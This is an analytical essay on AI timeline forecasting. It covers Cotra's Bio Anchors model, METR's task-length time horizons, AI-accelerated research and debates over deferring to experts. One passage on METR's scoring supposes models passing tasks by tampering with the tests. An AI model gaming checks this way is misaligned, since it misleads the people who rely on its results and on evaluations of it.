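The forecast date moves ten years later if the computing requirement is a thousand times larger, and ten years earlier if algorithmic efficiency triples every year. The assumption about efficiency therefore matters a lot, although it looks much more mundane than an estimate of the computation done by every worm in history.

In 2022, Alexander changed the anchor weights, the spending cap, GDP growth, the hardware price trend and the rate of algorithmic progress all at once. Faster algorithms made the date earlier while slower hardware and lower spending made it later, so the changes partly cancelled out and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. Alexander concluded that the changes didn't really do much, but he would have had to change the inputs separately to see which ones matter.

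### How Cotra changed her mind

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalled that the 2020 figures had been close to her all-things-considered view. She had since moved her median to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036.

Her most important reason in the *Two-year update* was a lower bar for "transformative". She had been imagining an AI that could do nearly all the work of a remote employee, especially scientific research. She now thought it would be enough to automate most of AI research, because the faster research would soon produce everything else. If humans alone would need ten more years to build an AI scientist, AI that made the field ten times as fast would cut that to one year.

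This also made short horizons more plausible. Cotra had expected that a transformative model would need to learn hard new skills quickly, and training that ability seems to require long horizons because each practice task takes a long time to finish. An AI that speeds up AI research might not need it. She had seen little evidence in the previous two years that fast learning now took less compute to train. So she moved the date mainly because she had changed her view of what the first transformative AI has to be able to do, and less because technical progress had surprised her.

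One commenter noticed that Cotra's new numbers implied a chance of almost 4% a year from 2036 to 2040, but only 1% a year in the 2040s. Cotra replied that some slowing made sense because the AI industry couldn't keep raising its spending so quickly for that long. The commenter agreed, but thought Cotra would have to be very sure the slowdown would start around 2040 to justify such a sharp drop.

By early 2026 Cotra was working at METR and basing her forecasts on what AI systems could do on software tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), published on Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that her month-old predictions for software engineering already looked much too conservative. She kept her estimate of a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2026. In her January forecasts on the same site, she had also given a 5% chance that AI would outperform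 top human experts by then. Her 2020 model had put the chance of transformative AI before 2030 at only about 8%.

### Which inputs were wrong

Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of the model allowed for AI speeding up AI research and moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox checked Davidson's inputs against data that Epoch AI had collected since 2020. Alexander reviewed the results in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026) and found that most of them also apply to Cotra's original model.

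The important quantity is effective compute, which is the computation a developer can buy multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. Cotra and Davidson forecast that it would grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of about 10.7. Over five years, that gap would make the forecast too low by a factor of more than 200. (The 3.6 is higher than the roughly 2.5 in the worked example, probably because Cotra expected spending to rise especially fast before 2025.)

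Their forecasts of spending and hardware prices were close, which is impressive given how strange the spending path looked in 2020. They didn't account for training runs getting longer, but their biggest error was in algorithmic progress. They had efficiency improving by 30% a year, while on Epoch AI's figures it tripled each year, a 200% improvement. On a logarithmic scale, that difference accounts for roughly three quarters of the error in the growth rate.

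Cotra had relied mostly on a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the best model of 2012, and found that the computation required fell by a factor of 44 over that period. She also drew on a summary of Katja Grace's 2013 study of progress in six areas of computing. Cotra assumed slower progress than either source suggested, for reasons that sound sensible. Large groups of researchers can aim at a narrow benchmark, but nobody can measure progress on a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. Such a model might also require several separate advances, for example in vision, language and movement.

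| Estimate | What it covers | Time to double efficiency | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace, 2013 | Six areas of computing, mostly not ML | 13 to 36 months | 1.3 to 1.9 times |
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | Matching AlexNet at image recognition | 16 months | 1.7 times |
| Cotra, 2020 | Training a transformative model | 24 to 36 months | 1.3 to 1.4 times |
| Epoch AI's data, used by Crox in 2025 | The most advanced AI models | About 8 months | 3 times |

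Alexander attributes the difference to the fact that matching a 2012 result is an easy task, on which researchers had already found most of the savings. Later research found that apparent rates of algorithmic progress differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. That makes the newer figure a better guide to leading models, but it is also a reason not to treat 3 as a constant, because nobody knows which rate will apply to whatever problems remain before AGI.

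When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the model gave AGI in 2030. Alexander counts this in favour of the method, since correcting one or two inputs would have produced, in 2020, roughly the date many forecasters now give. This is fair for the growth rates, which can now be compared with data. But nobody can check whether the training requirement of 10³³ FLOP was about right until someone builds a transformative AI, and agreement with today's forecasts is good evidence only if those forecasts are reliable.

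### Objections to the brain comparison

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the approach was wrong. He didn't trust the anchors, and he expected some new kind of AI to make the calculation irrelevant before the predicted date. Alexander illustrated the worry with a Victorian scientist who wonders when people will build ships that travel through space. The scientist measures the moon, because it travels through space, and works out when ships will be that big. The answer would be worthless even if the growth trend for ships were perfectly accurate.

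Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Yudkowsky had mostly attacked assumptions Cotra never made about how transformative AI would be developed. He also called the method the biggest input to his own timelines that didn't depend on deferring to others. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepted most of the weaknesses people had pointed out but still found the method useful for limiting the range of plausible dates.

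That defence has held up well for people who used Bio Anchors to argue that transformative AI was likely this century. It has held up less well for anyone who took the 8% figure to mean that they almost certainly had until 2030, because they were relying on the part of the distribution that now looks worst. The new kind of AI that Yudkowsky expected hasn't appeared either. As of 2026, Alexander thinks that progress has come from scaling, much as Cotra expected, but that Yudkowsky was right to expect AI before 2050.

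Alexander also argues that the odd anchors did little harm, because the high and low ones cancel out. The estimates barely change if you keep only the brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days. But the anchors cancel out because of the weights Cotra chose, and he admits that this may have been luck.

Another way to test the method is to check whether it would have predicted past events. A commenter on the *Two-year update* suggested building the model from 2018 information and seeing whether it predicted 2020. The raw lifetime anchor does badly on this kind of test because, as Epoch AI points out, it implies a substantial chance that the computation used for AlphaStar, an AI that played the video game StarCraft, would have been enough for transformative AI.

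A fairer test would use a narrower ability that machines already have, such as recognising objects in photographs. One could estimate how much computation the brain devotes to that ability, apply the same method, and check whether the predicted year is about right. Another commenter made a similar comparison for language. On a low estimate of its speed, a human brain performs about 10²³ FLOP in its first 30 years, while training GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³. The commenter judged GPT-3 equivalent to at most 10% of a brain, roughly the parts that handle language. By that estimate, the brain was at least ten times as efficient, though the two totals were fairly close.

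That looks like a success for the lifetime anchor, but it doesn't extend easily to the whole brain. If training 10% of a brain takes 3 × 10²³ FLOP, training all of it should take about 3 × 10²⁴. Google's PaLM, a 2022 language model, used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ without being transformative. But PaLM was trained for only one kind of ability, so the comparison is weak evidence against the anchor. Others in the discussion disagreed about which computation to count. One thought that evolution had in effect trained the brain before birth, which would make the human total far larger. The original commenter replied that the genome is much too small to hold more than a tiny part of what an adult brain has learned.

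The estimate depends heavily on taking the brain as the target, as a dispute about training data shows. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla result showed that language models could be trained with less computing power by using more data for each parameter. Cotra treated this as a reason for a later date, because she had fixed her model's size at 10¹⁵ parameters and a model that size would now need more data. A commenter found this baffling, since the old method still worked and a more efficient one could hardly delay anything. Someone else suggested that brains may be larger than they would need to be if people could read the whole internet, in which case a smaller model could match them. The first commenter's objection seems right unless human-level AI must be as large as a brain.

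Some critics also argued that data would run out before compute did. The report's median model needed 22 trillion data points, and one estimate put the public supply of text at about 3.2 trillion tokens, the fragments that language models read. A defender of the report, commenting on Cotra's announcement, replied that anyone who believes this can still use the framework by raising the training requirement and adding a trend for data collection. The same person thought Cotra's requirement was much too high but still called her report the best thing ever written on AI timelines. That seems reasonable, but it means two people can use the same framework and reach timelines that differ by decades.

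### What someone would need to know to judge the inputs

The inputs come from several fields, and machine learning covers only some of them.

| Input | Knowledge needed | How it has held up |
|---|---|---|
| The brain's FLOP per second | Neuroscience | Still uncertain by a factor of 10,000 |
| Parameters, data and horizon | Mostly ML | Nobody can check it yet |
| Price of computation | Chip technology and hardware economics | Close |
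| Spending on training | Investment and company finance | Close |
| Algorithmic efficiency | ML | Much too slow |
| What counts as transformative | Economics, and how AI research works | Cotra lowered the bar in 2022 |

The largest known error is in an ML input, which suggests that more ML knowledge in 2020 would have helped. A commenter on the *Two-year update* pointed out that Hernandez and Brown had found faster progress for some language and game-playing systems than for image recognition. Someone who knew the field well might have given those results more weight, since those systems were closer to the ones Cotra was forecasting.

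Another candidate is the penalty Cotra applied for AI being less efficient than nature. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* reports reader David Schneider-Joseph's observation that she based it largely on comparisons such as those of dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later, although ML algorithms changed enormously in that time. She made at least one comparison with actual AI, between DeepMind's StarCraft system and a honeybee, but it is hard to say what would count as equal performance.

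However, Cotra did have expert help. Paul Christiano, who has a doctorate in computer science and had worked at OpenAI, assisted her with the report and wrote the summary of Grace's study. Most of the better data on leading models came later. Cotra's reasons for expecting slower progress were also about ML, and an expert might well have given similar ones. An expert who had simply rejected her adjustment and used the published figure of 16 months would have moved the worked example from 2040 to 2036, less than half of the way to 2030.

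Noticing that this input was weak took less technical skill. Cotra had written that she had done very little research on algorithmic progress and spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed this out at the time and noted that the forecast relied on one paper about image classifiers. He mentioned both points almost in passing, while arguing that the whole model depended on Moore's law, which turned out to matter much less.

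Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had two more years of data than Cotra and guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed. He also criticised her for entering algorithmic efficiency and hardware prices as single values instead of ranges. If she had allowed for algorithmic efficiency growing by a factor of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 a year, she would have given early dates a much higher probability, even without knowing which end of the range was right.

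## Estimating timelines from task length and automated AI research

Many recent forecasts start from the work AI systems can already do instead of the computation in a brain. The usual measure is METR's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. If horizons keep growing as they have, then between late 2027 and spring 2030 models will reach tasks that take a person a full working year. This could happen sooner if AI speeds up its own development, or years later because test tasks differ from real research.

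### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. The shortest tasks, such as picking which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run about 30 times as fast.

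METR paid skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks and timed them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person took an hour and another took four, the task counts as two hours long. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate the length themselves. Each model then tried each task about eight times, and a program scored the results.

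For each model, the researchers fitted this curve:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability and equals 0.5 at zero, so a task as long as the horizon has a 50% chance of success. For example, with a horizon of one hour and β of 0.86 (using natural logarithms), the model succeeds on 80% of 12-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks.

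The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work unattended. A model may finish a one-hour task in three minutes, or run all night and still fail at it.

Finally, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line, which corresponds to a constant doubling time. The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for o3 (2025). The doubling time was 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. They trusted this slope more than any single model's horizon, because an easier task suite would raise every model's horizon together.

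### Current values and how far to trust them

In January 2026, METR (2026) revised the task suite and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. Even forecasters who knew the data well underestimated how fast horizons would grow. That month, Cotra forecast on Planned Obsolescence that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be under 15 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon at the time, about five hours. Within weeks, METR measured its successor, Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. In March, METR measured Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more.

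These numbers are much less precise than the earlier ones. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the suite has few very long tasks and the model passed most of the others. The human times for the long tasks are also most often guesses. METR doesn't consider its measurements above 16 hours reliable on that suite, so the Mythos figure is best read as a lower limit.

The results also became more sensitive to choices in the analysis. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, and the correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% but changed older ones less. If horizons double every four months, a 20% cut equals about five or six weeks of progress, so this correction hardly changes the estimated dates.

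The horizon can change more depending on how METR counts passes that a model got by tampering with the tests. Suppose a model passes half of all 16-hour tasks, but gets a fifth of those passes by cheating. If METR counts those passes as failures, the success rate falls to 40% and, with the same slope as in the earlier example, the horizon drops from 16 hours to about 10.

For most purposes a 50% success rate is also too low. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter, though they doubled about as fast. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) offers one possible explanation. If an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, its success rate halves with each fixed addition to the task's length. But this would make the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% horizon, and the real gap is larger, probably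 because tasks that take people the same time vary a lot in difficulty for AI.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned whether every doubling represents the same amount of progress. They refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, allowing difficulty to rise with human completion time at a varying rate instead of in a straight line. For the AI systems, 30-minute tasks were barely harder than two-minute tasks. Increasing the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. They didn't dispute the exponential trend, but a small improvement could have greatly lengthened the horizon of a model that crossed that range. They also noted that 29% of the tasks had no valid measured time and used an expert's estimate instead.

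METR extended its tests in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates public models on abilities relevant to AI research. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). On tasks that a program can check, time horizons were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

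### Extrapolating to a working year

A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times the 16-hour horizon of March 2026. That is about seven doublings (2⁷ = 128). Raising the requirement to three working years adds log₂(3), or about 1.6, doublings.

| Time per doubling | 2,000-hour tasks | 6,000-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (METR's rate since 2024) | Late 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| 4 months (close to more recent estimates) | Mid-2028 | Early 2029 |
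| 7 months (the original trend since 2019) | Spring 2030 | Early 2031 |

At the middle rate, tripling the required task length delays the date by only about six months. Two people who agree on the doubling time will therefore get similar dates, even if one thinks a year-long task is about the right test for transformative AI and the other thinks it is far too easy. Changing the doubling time from four months to seven delays the first date by almost two years.

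These dates all assume that the doubling time stays constant. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January revision, predicted that the fast growth since 2024 would slow in 2026 or 2027. It attributed the growth to reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful results. A company can increase the computing power for this stage very quickly while it is a small share of the total budget. Once it is a sizable share, it can only grow about as fast as the whole budget. The post still gave a median estimate of three years until AGI.

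*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, also extended METR's trend to tasks that take a 2,000-hour work year, excluding models with time horizons above 16 hours. It calculated a range of dates by resampling the models 10,000 times, so the range reflects uncertainty from the choice of models. The paper notes that the range leaves out uncertainty about METR's tasks.

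### Whether the tasks resemble real work

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argued that METR's tasks were so artificial that it was hard to say what the results meant at all. He pointed to differences from real work that METR itself had listed. For instance, a program has to be able to score every task, which leaves little room for judgement. Few tasks penalize mistakes, and none involves working with or against other agents. He also thought METR had used a very small and biased sample of people to measure how long the tasks take humans.

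Kwa and colleagues had looked for some of these problems. They rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as novelty or a changing environment, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. But performance improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy halves. They also tested models on real changes to METR's own software. Outside contractors took five to 18 times as long to make these changes as the code's maintainers did, and the models succeeded as often as one would expect from the contractors' times. So a "one-hour task" may take someone who knows the project only a few minutes.

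Companies have since published results from their own research. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimated that the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used such data to estimate an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's benchmark were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

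Those ratios look devastating for the benchmark, but if they stayed constant they would move the dates less than one might think. At four months per doubling, each correction to the starting horizon shifts the extrapolation as follows:

| Correction | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| Use Mythos Preview's 80% horizon, about 4 hours (Naam) | 8 months later |
| Count the time of people who know the code (Kwa and colleagues) | 9 to 17 months later |
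| Divide the horizon by 33 to match OpenAI's own tasks (Naam) | 20 months later |

The corrections overlap, so adding them up would count some problems twice. Naam also claims that the gap is growing, which matters more because it would change the slope. He found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts.

OpenAI's four percentages allow a rough check. If we assume typical lengths of three and six hours for the two groups of tasks, we can draw METR's type of curve through the two points for each month. The 50% horizon then rises from about 54 minutes in March to 2 hours 20 minutes in October, doubling every five months, which is close to METR's trend. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 17, doubling every 19 months. If these trends continued, the 50% horizon would reach 2,000 hours in late 2030 and the 80% horizon would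 reach it in 2046.

Neither date is reliable enough to plan around, because a curve through two points is very sensitive to error in either one, and researchers may have given the agents harder work as the agents improved. But the comparison shows how Naam and the people he criticises can both be describing the data correctly. The agents are getting much better at completing long tasks sometimes, and only slightly better at completing short ones dependably. Which of these matters depends on how easily someone can spot a failure and try again.

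### Adding AI that speeds up AI research

If AI helps to build its successors, the doubling time shouldn't stay constant. The AI Futures Project tries to account for this in its models by multiplying the ordinary rate of progress by a speed-up that grows as AI improves.

Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each doubling then makes research 10% faster. Seven doublings take about 21 months instead of 28, which moves the working-year date from mid-2028 to around the end of 2027. If each further doubling also needs 10% more research than the last, because the easy improvements have already been made, the two effects cancel and the doubling time stays at four months. The main disagreement about a self-sustaining speed-up is over which effect is larger. The speed-up is also easy to count twice, because a doubling time measured in 2026 already includes whatever help AI was giving by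 then.

The timelines model published with *AI 2027* in 2025 used two methods. One extended METR's trend to the horizon that a superhuman programmer would need. The other started from the date when AI would reach the top score on a set of machine learning research tasks, and added time for everything those tasks left out, such as large codebases and slow feedback. The second method depends heavily on guesswork because nobody has a good way to measure most of the missing abilities. These may well improve more slowly than those companies can test and train for directly.

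*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by a physicist who blogs as titotal, criticizes, among other things, the "superexponential" version of the first method, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, all later doublings together take only 36, so the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months wherever it started. It reaches 2,000 hours in about 21 months if it starts at 16 hours, and in about 36 months if it starts at one second. The forecast hardly changes whether today's AI can do two days' work or barely do anything, so it depends much more on the shape of the curve than on the evidence.

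He also objected that the curve fitted the historical data badly and that a graph the group had shared publicly didn't come from the model it appeared to illustrate. He didn't offer a better date. He thought nobody could forecast this well, and that people shouldn't base major life decisions on a rough model that looked rigorous.

Eli Lifland agreed with several of the criticisms and said the group would correct the model, but he defended faster-than-exponential growth. An AI that can do anything a person can could do tasks of any length, so if such an AI ever arrives, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any constant doubling time allows. Going from one-year tasks to two-year tasks may also require fewer new skills than going from one minute to two. These are good reasons to expect doubling times to shorten eventually, but they don't show that this has started or that 10% per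 doubling is about right. Lifland also defended publishing such models, because people have to make decisions anyway and he thought an explicit rough model was better than an unstated one.

In December 2025 the group replaced this model with one that treats the automation of coding separately from the improvement of AI's research judgement, and includes limits on the computing power available for experiments. The new model gave later dates, but the group moved them earlier in the spring, after horizons had grown faster than forecasters such as Cotra expected.

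Lifland and colleagues based their November revision on METR's figure of 1.9 for the speed-up at Anthropic. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the increase. Since 80% of 0.9 is 0.72, AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI doesn't provide that much speed-up until five months later.

Both the total speed-up and AI's share of the increase are uncertain. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a total speed-up from 1.3 to 3. If AI caused 80% of the increase, the AI-driven speed-up would be between 1.24 and 2.6. If the total is 1.9 but AI caused only half of the increase, the AI-driven speed-up is 1.45.

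### Whether the speed-up can sustain itself

The Indian Express reported that METR is confident faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it, but METR didn't think these could explain why it had lasted so long, Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI that improves itself with little human help). METR also saw no significant bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted that analysis from the public version.

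Other evidence suggests a smaller role for AI. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration, and left open how much came from AI. He adds that Anthropic had been catching up with its competitors, which is usually easier than leading. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out, but outsiders can't test them.

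The staff's own estimates of their productivity are hard to interpret. Users of Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months before. If that applied to all the company's work, progress would be far more than twice as fast. People may overestimate how much AI helps them, or AI may speed up only some of the work. If 45% of the work became 12 times as fast and the rest didn't change, overall progress would be 1.7 times as fast. Even if that 45% became infinitely fast, overall progress would be only 1.8 times as fast.

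OpenAI asked researchers how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. Answers to this question may be harder to exaggerate. The median was 40%, and by that measure six people with agents are worth ten without them. OpenAI also reported that people remained central to the research, and METR found that most of the acceleration at Anthropic came from researchers using AI as an assistant.

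Fairly good evidence suggests that AI is speeding up research in at least one company, but the evidence that the speed-up will sustain itself is much weaker. It would do so only if AI took over enough of the remaining work to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements. METR's November tests are the most relevant evidence against this happening immediately, since the models couldn't design a useful evaluation, which is a normal part of AI research. But METR tested public models, and it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role at Anthropic. We can't tell from a year of faster progress whether the rate will keep rising or settle at about twice the old one.

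### What a generalist can check

A careful person with no machine learning background can check the date arithmetic, vary the doubling time and notice when a curve reaches infinity regardless of the data. They can also refit METR's public data. ErnestScribbler (2026) did this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, with AI writing practically all of the code. METR had treated the human time for each task as exact, so ErnestScribbler allowed for errors in those times and for failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less stable, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

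At four months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 corresponds to about five months. The doubling time itself could be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, because those tasks would then look too short compared with the easier ones. Even with more knowledge of machine learning, ErnestScribbler couldn't have tested this without more data, which they requested from METR.

Machine learning experience would help in judging whether the tasks resemble research. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models at scale. To weigh these figures, a reader needs some experience of how often each kind of work delays a project, and whether a failed launch wastes ten minutes or a week of expensive computing time. Code that passes every automatic test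 may also be so badly organised that nobody can build on it, and someone who has maintained a large codebase is more likely to notice.

Experience helped less in guessing the overall speed-up. Mowshowitz noted that METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had studied the question closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026.

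## Arguments for and against deferring on timelines

Someone who can't judge how much AI is speeding up research has to take that judgement from somebody who can, and it may seem sensible to take the whole timeline from them too. The argument for doing so has three premises:

- Somebody else can judge better than the person asking when AGI will arrive.
- The person asking can find out who that is at a reasonable cost.
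- The person mainly wants an accurate date.

If all three are true, the person should adopt the better judge's view, even if their own impression differs. People routinely reason this way about medicine and law. Nanda had thought little about biosecurity and was happy to defer on it to people such as Gregory Lewis, who has written in defence of deferring.

This argument is about what to believe, but people also defer because someone in charge asks them to. If the director of a foundation tells staff to plan for AGI by 2030, those who privately expect it in 2045 can still use 2030 as a working assumption. That lets a group carry out one plan without agreeing on everything. But a director often knows more than the staff, so the staff can easily come to believe the assumption without examining it.

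Someone else almost certainly judges timelines better than a newcomer does, but even the best forecaster available may not be very good. Lifland moved his median by about three years after a single report, so anyone who had deferred to him should have been ready for an error at least that large. A person who defers should therefore adopt the forecaster's uncertainty along with the median, and perhaps add some.

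A forecaster who can predict better than a student when advanced AI will arrive may still be a worse judge of what the student should do about it. A student who reads a forecaster's article and imagines what the forecaster would advise is relying on someone who knows more about AI but nothing about the student's savings, talents or other job offers. It is safer to defer on timelines and work out the plan separately.

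### Experts who differ by decades

The claim that a newcomer can tell who judges best is much harder to defend. In *AI Timelines* (2023), Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, hosted a three-hour written discussion between Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI. Each had spent at least hundreds of hours on the subject. He asked them when AI would be able to replace 99% of the jobs people were then doing fully remotely.

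| Forecaster | Median | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 4 years | Training mostly on short tasks would be enough, and AI engineers would soon speed up research |
| Cotra | 13 years | Models were poor at learning new skills, and making them useful takes a lot of work |
| Erdil | 40 years | The usual way of modelling AI progress could easily be missing something important |

Cotra and Kokotajlo both used the compute framework from Bio Anchors, with Davidson's additions for AI that speeds up AI research. They also agreed on many weaknesses of language models. Cotra pointed out that models learned badly from a few examples and behaved erratically on strange inputs. Kokotajlo replied that a large group of AI agents could notice and recover from mistakes. Cotra accepted this but doubted it would all work within four years.

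Kokotajlo also thought transformative AI would probably arrive while companies could still scale up training just by spending more on chips that were already available. Cotra thought it would probably arrive later, when growth would depend on how fast the chip industry could expand.

Erdil was unsure about the framework itself. He gave a 50% chance that in 30 years he would look back on Davidson's model and think it had captured most of what mattered. If it had, he expected a date near Cotra's; otherwise, he saw no clear path to AGI and expected a much longer wait. He hadn't found a particular error, but he saw no reason to trust his own reasoning as much as the other two seemed to trust theirs. For instance, he had once thought the evolution anchor was a solid upper bound, and only later noticed that it lacked a statistical correction that could have mattered, though it turned out not to.

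Cotra answered that the framework deserved more than even odds because it covers many possible routes to AGI. She added that the past forecasters who had come anywhere close had mostly based their forecasts on computing power. Kokotajlo thought building models and debating them was a much better guide than distrust of wild conclusions.

A newcomer choosing between four years and 40 has to decide how much to discount a plausible model, given that plausible models often fail. Knowing that all three people are experts doesn't help with this, and a machine learning course wouldn't help much either.

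A newcomer who can't choose among the three might average their medians. The ordinary mean is 19 years, while the geometric mean, which suits quantities that differ by large factors, is about 13. Without Erdil, the geometric mean falls to about seven years, and without Kokotajlo it rises to about 23. So the answer depends largely on whom the newcomer counts as an expert. Averaging whole probability distributions would be better than averaging medians, but the choice of people would still matter a great deal.

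Cotra described how she did this herself. She gave the most weight to Carl Shulman, a researcher who had most often been right when they disagreed, but thought he was too inclined to expect people to pursue the best strategy aggressively. She also acknowledged that Kokotajlo had been more right than she was in 2020 about how developers would build transformative AI and how quickly things would progress. But useful products had arrived later than she had expected. After she took all of this into account, her median was still nine years later than Kokotajlo's.

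Evidence since 2023 has mostly moved forecasters toward Kokotajlo's end of the range, but a newcomer in 2023 couldn't have used that evidence. His four years don't end until late 2027, so the question is still open.

One could also defer to company leaders. Forethought quotes a January 2025 prediction by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Amodei sees models before the public does, but his company raises money from people who believe such predictions. Someone who defers to him is putting inside information ahead of independence. Deferring to Metaculus also takes a judgment, because it means trusting a method that works well on other questions.

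Nanda suggests asking whether an expert would find out if they were wrong. He is much more willing to disagree with moral philosophers than with mathematicians, because mathematicians learn whether their proofs work. By that standard, nobody is a well-tested expert on when AGI will arrive. At best, a forecaster has a record of shorter-range predictions, such as those Cotra makes each January.

### Judging a forecaster by past predictions

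A dispute about Yudkowsky shows how hard it is to use even a long public record when deciding whom to defer to. By 2022 he was telling people that misaligned AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, replied in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. Garfinkel gave six examples of what he saw as overconfidence and said he had cherry-picked them.

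Two of the examples were clear misses. In 1999, when Yudkowsky was about 20, he guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010, and he expected it to cause human extinction by default. In 2001, his group expected to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The other examples are more open to dispute. For instance, in a 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky expected a small team with little computing power to have a few deep insights and produce an AI that would rapidly improve itself. Garfinkel thought the importance of data and computing power since then was strong evidence against this view. He also thought Yudkowsky had overrated several arguments for AI risk and had never publicly taken his mixed record into account.

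The strength of two missed predictions as evidence against a forecaster depends on how the critic chose them. Suppose a good forecaster gets half of such predictions wrong and a poor one gets 90% wrong. If a person has made only two predictions, the chance of missing both is 81% for a poor forecaster and 25% for a good one, so two misses favour "poor" by about three to one. But if a critic picked the two misses from a list of 20 predictions, they are almost no evidence, because even the good forecaster would almost certainly have missed at least two. A cherry-picked list can still show what kind of mistake a person makes, and Garfinkel mainly argued that Yudkowsky's mistakes were all dramatic and confident.

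Critics replied that Yudkowsky had been very young and had long since disowned his early work. The prediction from 2001 had come with a warning that it was only a guess. One critic was confident that they could write an even more damaging list about any other leading figure in the same community. Garfinkel later agreed that he should have explained how he chose the examples and either defended his claim about deference properly or dropped it. But he didn't accept that the nanotechnology prediction was like a silly school essay, because Yudkowsky had devoted years to it and it closely resembled his current prediction about AI.

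Another critic thought Garfinkel was measuring the wrong thing, because people who open up a new subject have to make big claims and will get some wrong, while someone with a clean record may never have made one. On this view, Yudkowsky's record is a reason to take his ideas seriously, though not to adopt his probabilities. Garfinkel agreed that originality and reliability are different, but people who plan around AI risk need to know whether the risk is closer to 5% or 99%.

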